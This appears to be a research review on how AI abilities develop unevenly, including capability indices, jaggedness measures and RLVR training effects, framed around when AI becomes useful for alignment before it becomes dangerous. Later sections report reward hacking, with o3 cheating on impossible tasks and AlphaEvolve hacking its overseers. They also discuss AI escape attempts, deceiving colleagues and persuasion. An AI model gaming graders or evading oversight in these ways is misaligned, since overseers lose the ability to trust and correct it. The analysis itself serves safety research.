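Component analysis treats an improvement from 50% to 55% as equal to one from 90% to 95%, although the second may be much harder. Exam designers often use item response theory instead, which assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI uses it to combine benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

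score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model two units above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as enough benchmarks have models in common.

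The index ranks models well, but the distances between them depend on the assumed curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that other curves can fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently. It also argues that benchmark designers choose tests that separate the current models, so the index partly measures what those designers find interesting. The index can show which of two models is ahead, but it can't measure the band's width in any sense that matters for safety.

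The index can also show whether a developer's models are unusually strong or weak in particular domains. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's estimated difficulty and recalculates a model's capability from only its mathematics scores or only its software scores. Using this measure, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirmed the pattern in the second component. Most generations of Claude were better at software and worse at mathematics than their general index would predict.

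However, the gap in mathematics seems to be closing. The mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index, on a scale where GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic first aimed for strong coding and achieved it, and then its models largely caught up in mathematics. The data don't show whether they caught up because coding practice eventually helps with mathematics or because Anthropic started working on mathematics too.

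### Four abilities instead of one

A single index fits test scores poorly when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and not much better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single ordering from less to more capable can fit the results on both kinds of test.

In September 2026, researchers at an AI policy group extended Epoch's index to four abilities and added groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability. The researchers chose a name for each ability after seeing which benchmarks depended mostly on it.

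| Ability | Benchmarks that mainly define it | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract puzzles | probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | chemistry, biology and other science questions, hard mathematics | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | long software and freelance tasks | about level with skilled generalists |
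| Legacy question answering | older, mostly saturated tests | unclear, because no leading model has taken these tests |

The second row is less dramatic than it sounds. The best model scored 81% on one set of multiple-choice chemistry questions, against 43% for human experts, but the questions cover a whole field and test breadth of recall more than the ability to do research. The last row may reflect the age of the tests more than a distinct ability, because the AI models that people beat there all date from mid-2024 or earlier.

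The data behind this model are sparse. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many sets of abilities can explain so few scores, and at first repeated runs of the analysis gave different answers. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. They also had to assume that a new release in a model family is usually better than the one before.

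With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities, but they did not all place people at the same levels. Six runs gave the placements in the table. The other four fitted the scores equally well, but placed the best models below the average adult on fluid intelligence, and placed people so much lower on agentic work that AI would soon overtake every group.

The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the one-ability version did. This is good evidence that a single scale can't describe both people and AI. It is weaker evidence that AI models differ from one another in four ways, because part of the improvement probably comes from no longer forcing people and AI into the same order. The differences between AI models matter more for the band, because they determine whether a developer could build a useful model without also building a dangerous one.

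### Why the additive version won

The four-ability model adds up a test-taker's weighted abilities and puts the total through the S-shaped curve. The researchers also tried the opposite assumption, that a benchmark needs all its abilities at once. That version puts each ability through its own curve and multiplies the results.

For example, a benchmark might depend equally on coding and planning, with all difficulties set to zero. Model X has an ability of 3 in coding and −1 in planning, and model Y has an ability of 1 in both.

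| Rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 88% | 88% |
| Product | 26% | 53% |

If real scores followed the product rule, uneven models would do much worse than even ones with the same average. But fitting this version never produced a stable answer. A compromise between the two rules did produce one, though only under heavy constraints, and its predictions were worse.

The researchers couldn't estimate the product version from these data, but that doesn't show that it fits badly. The analysis of the additive version also failed to settle on an estimate until they added assumptions, and the product version is harder to estimate because a low score could come from a lack of either ability. The result therefore doesn't show that abilities add up in the real world, or that a gap in an AI's abilities offers little protection.

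When abilities rise together, test scores are also poor evidence about which rule is correct. An even model, like profile B, can get the same result under both rules. Distinguishing the rules requires uneven models, and correlations of around 0.7 between benchmarks mean that few models are very uneven.

Averaging also hides the rule. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions need only coding and the other half need only planning. The overall score is the average of the two skills, so it looks additive even though coding skill doesn't help with any of the planning questions. The data included only one score per benchmark, not the answers to individual questions, so they couldn't have shown this.

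Finally, a benchmark question is usually much shorter than a research project or an attempt at a catastrophe. A model that fails one question can still get credit for the next, whereas an attack on a power company fails if the AI gets into the network but can't work out what to do there. The compromise version's poor predictions are some evidence that benchmark scores are roughly additive, but success at causing a catastrophe could still be limited by the weakest of the abilities it requires.

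### Measuring unevenness against people

Morris and colleagues worked out an example of their jaggedness index with real scores. For each task, take the AI's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation s, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ)/s

A z of 1 means that the AI is one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group. (The full method caps extreme values, for instance at 3 and −3, but no value here reaches the cap.) The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the AI's z-scores:

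J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. An AI that is better than people by the same amount at everything has J = 0, and so does one that is equally worse at everything.

The example compares two of Google's models on AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Contestants averaged 6.24 correct answers on AIME 2025, with a standard deviation of 3.5. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

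| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 13.20 of 15 | 14.25 of 15 |
| Mathematics z | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Puzzle score | 41% | 75% |
| Puzzle z | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is half of 3.01, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is half of 1.82, or 0.91. The newer model was stronger and less jagged because its puzzle score rose closer to its score on the other task.

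Two tasks are very little evidence, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. A ceiling also exaggerates the trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 88% of the points in the contest, so its successor had much less room to improve there than on the puzzles. Perfect scores on both tests would give z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and a jaggedness index of 0.47 rather than zero, because the human results differ between the tests. The comparison groups also differ, since people who enter a selective mathematics contest are much better at mathematics than most adults. Choosing different people could change the index even if the AI stayed the same.

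Time gives a scale with more room at the top. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human professionals, that the AI completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated this for nine existing benchmarks. (METR is a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own.)

In March 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, contest mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, so the comparison between domains is now more useful than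 the horizon lengths themselves.

Although the gap in computer use is fifty-fold, it fits a single curve quite well. Fifty-fold is 5.6 doublings, which at four months each take just under two years. This matches METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. Every AI may be following the same path, with some abilities arriving later. If so, developers can use the delay but may not be able to choose which ability lags.

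The delay could also come from inaccurate mouse clicks. On one of the computer-use benchmarks, they accounted for 75% of the failures its creators examined. A better way to click might close much of the gap without any change in the AI's reasoning.

METR warns that its data cover few domains with short horizons and that many benchmarks lacked proper human timings. Most of the benchmarks are also cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on (the training experiments test this directly), so the gaps in ability between real-world tasks may be larger. For some benchmarks, a time horizon isn't meaningful. Questions about hour-long videos are only slightly harder for AI than questions about short ones, so answering them doesn't show that the AI can do long tasks.

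METR still expects time horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The latest listed update, from May 2026, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The test therefore can't reliably measure the strongest abilities or how far they exceed the weaker ones.

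The main time horizon also combines abilities that matter to different edges of the band. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI needs the first two to run alignment experiments, and the third could help it break into critical systems. A single number for all three can't show whether the AI's useful abilities are ahead of its dangerous ones.

### Consistency on easy questions

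A time horizon at 50% reliability also doesn't measure how dependable an AI is. Kelly and colleagues designed their exam to measure this on easy questions. Its 544 prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models all solved every family when allowed a few tries, but they did worse when they had to be right every time. Across the 18 models, the gap between the two results ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. So models that can solve nearly the same questions may differ greatly in how reliably they solve them.

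The exam doesn't show how common such failures are, because its designers selected questions that models fail. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that people could easily solve it and that a leading model's failure would seem absurd. The exam is good for finding weak spots and comparing models on them, but models would fail a randomly chosen easy question far less often.

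Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. If a model misreads a picture, further reasoning may not correct the mistake. Models from several companies have this weakness, so it is an example of unevenness that AI systems share and little evidence that their ability profiles differ.

Unreliability could hinder an AI's attempts to escape more than its research, because colleagues can correct research mistakes, while a single mistake may expose a secret escape attempt. A brilliant but careless AI could therefore be useful before it is dangerous, at least while people check its work.

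### Could the abilities come apart?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could explain the correlations. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

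AI has sometimes looked like one world and sometimes like the other. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text from the web, but they beat specialized systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't also become exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries might be stronger evidence, though they could spend this way even if the benefits spread widely.

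Benchmark scores look much the same whether abilities are tied together or can be developed separately. Suppose that experimental skill and strategic reasoning each depend only on what a company spends on them. If every company divides its money equally between the two, richer companies will have higher levels of both, and the correlation across companies will be perfect. Yet any of them could build an AI that is good at experiments and poor at strategy by spending the money differently. The correlation reflects how the companies currently divide their budgets, so it doesn't show what would happen if one of them changed that division.

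Developers work in a similar way. Krakauer notes that models are not independent draws from a natural population. Companies train them on overlapping internet data, design each to improve on the last, and aim at the same well-known benchmarks. Removing the time trend, as Krakauer did, doesn't remove these common causes. A company with more computing power and better engineers than its rivals could be ahead on every benchmark at the same date, even if each ability needed its own training.

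The choice of data also leaves out some of the best examples of separate abilities. Epoch AI requires scores on at least four benchmarks for its general index, and the component analysis required eight, so AlphaGo could not have qualified for either. Epoch also notes that a highly specialized model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own domain. Any study of general-purpose models will find some generality because the models were selected for it.

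A weak correlation between two benchmarks wouldn't prove that they measure separate abilities either. The correlation can be weak because one benchmark is noisy or nearly saturated, or because a model has trouble with the required answer format. Even if current models had clearly different strengths, those differences might disappear with further training, as Claude's gap in mathematics seems to be doing.

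The abilities that matter most for the band are also largely missing from the data. The benchmarks mainly test mathematics, science, coding, puzzles and computer use. They barely test planning over months against opponents, persuading a suspicious employee, or judging whether an argument about a future AI's motives is sound. These abilities might follow general capability as closely as the tested ones do, but a correlation between coding and mathematics scores can't show that they do.

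To find out, researchers have to change one ability on purpose. They can take two copies of the same model, train one further on a single kind of task, and test both on everything else. If training only experimental skill always improves strategic reasoning too, the deep reading is right about those two abilities, and this method can't produce profile A.

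## Training experiments: why abilities jump where answers can be checked

AI companies already change particular abilities deliberately and on a large scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they train a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the new major stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). If this training improved other abilities by a similar amount, AI systems would stay close to a single curve. If it mostly improved mathematics and code, companies could push some abilities far ahead of others, though not necessarily the ones that would keep a system in the band.

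### How the training works

RLVR usually starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little practice at solving problems. Training then repeats four steps.

1. Give the model a problem and sample several answers. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. Check each answer with a program. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. In coding, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
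3. Compare each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem.
4. Adjust the model so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

A popular algorithm for the last two steps is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes as a more stable and memory-efficient variant of an older method. It gives answer i the advantage

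Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward. Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so rare successes have the strongest effect.

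If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model therefore learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If it solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups are mixed in this way. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, only 8% are, and at 0.1% fewer than 1% are, so the model learns least from the problems furthest beyond its ability.

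A model needs many answers to learn much this way. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems per round for 200 rounds, or about 1.6 million answers in total. They also limited how far each round could change the model. Once a word in a good answer had become 28% more likely than when the model wrote it, making it even more likely brought no benefit.

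*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RLVR to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. The first widely studied case was DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Karpathy's review describes how models trained like this learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches, without anyone showing them how. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a problem from the AIME mathematics contest, and an update four months later used about 23,000.

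### Why mathematics and code

Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that the best predictor of which tasks AI will master is how well it can practise them. The practice environment must be resettable (the AI can start again after a failure), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Mathematics and code meet all three conditions. Creative work, strategic work, and tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense usually don't, so progress on them depends on imitation or on improvements that happen to carry over from other training.

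In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei makes almost the same prediction with a longer list of conditions. A task is easy to train on if everyone agrees what a good solution is, and if checks take seconds, can run many at a time, closely track real quality, and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Many tasks, such as Sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to do. Others are much harder to check. Inventing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

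These conditions matter because a right-or-wrong check gives the model at most one bit of information, and R1 had to write thousands of words to get it. Leech (2025), in the editorial for that year's *Shallow Review of AI Safety*, cites an estimate that a model learns between a thousand and a million times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from training on example answers. Reinforcement learning can make up for this only on tasks where each attempt takes few resources. The expense also forces developers to choose which tasks to train on, so the spikes depend on commercial priorities as well as on what can be checked.

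OpenAI's recent work in mathematics shows how strong a model can become in one area. On October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project (2026) reported in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error.

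Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. It is fast, can check many proofs at once, and doesn't overlook sign errors, so it is close to an ideal source of rewards for training. A model can also use Lean while working and keep trying until a proof passes. The manuscripts alone can't show how much of the success came from training and how much from checking along the way, but both depend on having a checker.

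Test scores probably exaggerate how far this progress extends. Wei points out that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions, since a test that was slow or controversial to score would have been unlikely to become popular. Researchers therefore measure AI mostly on the kinds of tasks that RLVR improves.

Morris and colleagues suggest that RLVR may also make AI more jagged because it encourages improvement on specific goals. In their own comparison of Gemini models on two tasks, however, jaggedness fell. Leech found that the jaggedness of AI models rose in 2025, using ADeLe, a test system that measures several abilities separately. This trend deserves more weight because ADeLe covers more abilities than the Gemini comparison. Leech also considered Grok 4, apparently a major test of RLVR at scale, the most jagged model of all, but this is a personal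 impression.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

RLVR could improve a model's score by teaching it to solve problems it could never solve before. It could also just make the model solve reliably what it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the model many tries. The pass@k score is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try, the chance is

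pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one try while lowering the share it solves at least once in a thousand tries. For example, on a test with two problems, a model might solve the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time before training. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second.

| | 1 try | 1,024 tries |
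|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | almost 100% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared RLVR models with their starting models on mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The RLVR models did better with one try, but the starting models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. In another run, the score with one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the score with 256 tries kept falling.

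Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the RLVR model's answers. These were about as likely as the base model's own more typical answers. They concluded that RLVR makes the model use its existing reasoning more efficiently and doesn't create new reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise the score at every number of tries, with the new ability coming from the stronger model.

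This method can count lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 16 random guesses would include it 99% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). By this measure, RLVR helped at every number of tries.

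Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to a few dozen of the hardest problems that the models had solved, and found that the base model had at least one valid solution for nearly all of them. That sample is too small to settle the matter for a whole benchmark. Their coding results answer the objection better, because guessing won't pass a full set of software tests, and the base models still overtook the RLVR models on coding.

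The differences can also be tiny when models get many tries. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 tries and the RLVR model solved 19. Because of this result, the developers canceled a planned longer training run. Cheng and colleagues gave a version of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, 1,024 tries at each AIME problem. RLVR lowered the score from 90% to 83% on the 2024 contest and raised it from 77% to 83% on the 2025 contest. Each contest has 30 problems, so both changes amount to two problems.

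The evidence that training adds new abilities is stronger on tasks that the base model nearly always fails. On BoxNet, a puzzle task, training on mathematics raised the same Qwen model's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 tries. Adding some coding problems to the training raised the 1,024-try score to 67%. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) had also reported that much longer training broadens the range of problems a model can solve.

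*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of averages. During training, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, and stopped solving others that the base model could solve. Part of that gain could be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 500 has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 tries, and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256 even if the model doesn't change. But training only on the hardest group of problems raised the overall score with 256 tries above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which such luck doesn't explain.

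Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They began with a network that recognizes handwritten digits, because they could control everything it learned. They first trained it on data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then used GRPO to train it further on easy (common) digits, hard (rare) digits or an equal mixture.

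Training on easy digits made the network better at what it already did well but reduced the range of images it could classify within several tries. Training on hard digits widened the range at first, but then the network began to forget the easy ones. Networks with no earlier training didn't have the problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that RLVR also leaves the internal features of language models largely unchanged, so easy problems improve quickly and hard ones slowly.

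On this account, hard problems can teach a model something new, but in mathematics, where it already knows a lot, forgetting hides the gain. The gain is visible in an unfamiliar domain, where the model has less to forget. This seems to me the most plausible reading of the dispute, although a digit classifier is very different from a frontier model.

Sharpening doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) studied a small Qwen model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with RLVR. If RLVR only made likely answers more likely, exaggerating the base model's preferences should have produced the same gain, but it didn't consistently. Cheng and colleagues sorted the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. RLVR reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy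 absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding question, the base model compared every pair of positions each time, while the trained model usually did a faster binary search. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time, so many of these strategies were probably rare in the base model rather than new.

Whether training creates a new ability or makes a rare one reliable matters less for the band than the dispute suggests, because either way the model can do tasks that were practically beyond it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by making the parts of a long solution reliable enough to combine. Small weaknesses compound, as in Kremer's model. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. If training raises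 each step to 98%, the model completes the task 67% of the time without having learned any new step.

Making a rare success routine adds most to danger on steps that an AI can't safely repeat, such as deceiving a suspicious colleague.

Pretraining still limits the gains from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to control both stages of training. Models that better predicted their pretraining data played better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more data improved faster. This may help to explain why test scores have such a large general component, since a better base model would gain more from practice in every domain, even if practice in one domain did nothing for the others.

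### Gains and losses outside the training domain

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on mathematics with training a model to imitate worked solutions. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over more broadly to other domains, and it did less damage to the model's other abilities.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's open Gemma family, on the same collection of mathematics problems, then tested them on 18 benchmarks. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

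| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after RLVR | Qwen after imitation | Gemma before | Gemma after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
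| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

After RLVR, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Training on the same problems made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, but made Gemma worse at planning and better at using tools. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training further improved its coding and planning but lowered its scores for using tools and following instructions.

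Some of these score changes may reflect the form or length of the model's answers rather than its ability. Qwen scored 42.2% on another science test before training and exactly 0% after imitation. A model that had forgotten some science would still get a few questions right, so the zero probably reflects answers that were in the wrong form or ran past the length limit. Answer length may also explain some gains. Qwen's score for answering questions in a conversation rose from 11.8% to 53.6% after RLVR, perhaps because the base model had never learned to give a short answer and stop.

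Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that RLVR changes which strategies a model tends to use. Strategies that work on the training problems become more common on any problem the model treats as similar. The model improves on a new problem if those strategies also work there, but gets worse if the problem needs a strategy that training has made less common, even though the model hasn't lost that strategy completely. The outcome depends on which strategies the model tended to use before training, so the same training can have opposite effects on two models.

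Other experiments trained models on one domain at a time. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whether it practised mathematics or one of three other domains, including puzzles. Since practising puzzles helped that much, a large part of the gain probably came from general skills, such as working through a problem and stating an answer clearly. But logic and puzzle skills hardly improved unless the model practised them directly, and science was in between.

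*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum performance for models trained on mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning. In nine of the twelve cases where a model was trained on one domain and tested on another, the guaranteed minimum was higher than the base model's. Training on mathematics helped in every other domain, but training on the other domains did little for mathematics, and training on database queries seems to have harmed it. This conflicts with the 20-point gains from any kind of training, so even the direction of transfer may depend on the model and the measure.

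Spillover is also hard to forecast. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 rounds of training and used them to predict scores up to round 350. The predictions were accurate for mathematics but erratic for coding and planning. A developer may therefore be able to predict roughly how much a model will improve at the tasks it is trained on, but not how its other abilities will change.

These results count against a strict version of Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability sets the level of all the others. Two copies of one model can have different strengths and weaknesses after training, and some abilities can fall while mathematics rises. But the results don't show that developers can choose which abilities stay weak. Planning is the tested skill closest to strategic reasoning, and training on mathematics raised it by 12 points in one model and lowered it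 by 4 in the other. The planning questions were also short and involved no opponents.

### Practice without a checker

Much valuable work has no answer key, and companies want to train their models on it too. One approach uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. For a review of a safety argument, the criteria might be that the review identifies the main assumption, considers an alternative explanation, cites relevant evidence and reaches a conclusion that follows. A second AI model checks the answer against each criterion, the share of criteria met becomes the reward, and the rest of the training works as before.

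A grader can also judge the answer as a whole or score each step of the reasoning. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) notes that existing methods struggle in complex, open-ended domains and proposes a grader model that reasons critically about an answer before scoring it. It is uncertain whether such methods can improve open-ended work the way RLVR improved mathematics. At the end of 2025, Leech judged it still unclear, after two years of trying, whether training on checkable tasks improves performance on uncheckable ones.

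The main danger is reward hacking, where a model gets the reward without doing the task well. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* warns that this can happen with both hand-written reward rules and grader models. GRPO can turn a small weakness in a grader into a large one. Suppose that out of eight answers to a hard question, one is sound, three are wrong but convincing enough to fool the grader, and four are obviously bad. The first four get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, which gives each of the first four an advantage of +1 and each of the rest −1. Training then makes all four rewarded answers more likely, by about the same amount each, so most of what the model learns from them is how to write wrong answers that fool the grader.

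This problem gets worse on harder questions, because sound answers become rarer while convincing wrong ones may not. This is why Bowkis and colleagues worry about agents that learn from human approval. The problem arises in the same way whether the grader is a person or a model.

Models exploit programs as well. Leech reports that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, cheated on more than 2% of hard but normal tasks and on 44% of impossible ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei considers perhaps the best public example of exploiting easy verification, also hacked the systems overseeing it. Checkability is a matter of degree, since a proof checker like Lean is much harder to fool than a set of software tests, which may miss the case where the code fails.

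People can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and thorough tests for a program. In alignment research, a team could secretly train a model to misbehave under certain conditions and then ask a second AI to find the fault. Because the team knows the answer, it can score the second AI's report automatically. However, that AI would be practising on faults that people knew how to plant, which may not resemble faults that arise by accident.

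### Checkable research and checkable harm

Some parts of alignment research suit RLVR well. An AI can practise making experiments run faster, building classifiers that detect deception in labelled examples, or searching for inputs that make a model break its rules. A program can measure success at each of these tasks, but not whether a test for deception will still work on a much more capable model, or whether the argument for trusting a new system is sound. AI should therefore become useful sooner for experimental alignment research than for conceptual research, which is judged mainly by argument.

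RLVR tends to push a system towards profile A, where it can speed up research with human help but isn't ready for a handoff.

The same training also improves some dangerous abilities. Finding flaws in software meets all three of Karpathy's conditions. An AI can restart a copy of the program after each failed attack, make thousands of attempts in parallel, and check whether each one made the program crash or leak data. An AI could practise this almost as efficiently as contest mathematics. Even without such practice, an AI that had learned to write and debug complex code would already have many of the skills needed to find these flaws.

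Other routes to catastrophe give an AI much less chance to practise. An experiment with a real virus takes days and costs money, and an AI can't start over with a colleague who has become suspicious. A long campaign to gain power can't be checked against known answers or repeated. If every route required one of these abilities, training on checkable tasks would widen the band, because it would raise usefulness faster than danger. But if hacking alone could cause a catastrophe, the same training would move a system towards being unmanageable as well as towards being useful.

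Graders can easily report whether an argument convinced them, but it is hard to check whether the argument is right. A developer who trains a model on conceptual research by rewarding arguments that convince graders would be rewarding persuasiveness along with soundness, and could make the model better at persuasion, a dangerous ability, while trying to make it better at research.

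## Training experiments: raising or removing one ability

RLVR changes a model's ability profile mostly as a side effect of which tasks a program can check. Developers can also try to change one ability on purpose. If they could remove a dangerous ability or strengthen a useful one without affecting the others, they could build systems like profile A. Experiments so far suggest that such selective changes work much better for knowledge of particular facts than for skills, which share many components with one another.

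### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to train it without texts from which it could learn that subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered this material out of the training data for some of them.

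The full filter had two stages.

1. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A program then searched the training data for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to raise concern and went straight through.
2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, judged the remaining 8% and rejected those that looked hazardous.

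The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the search had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

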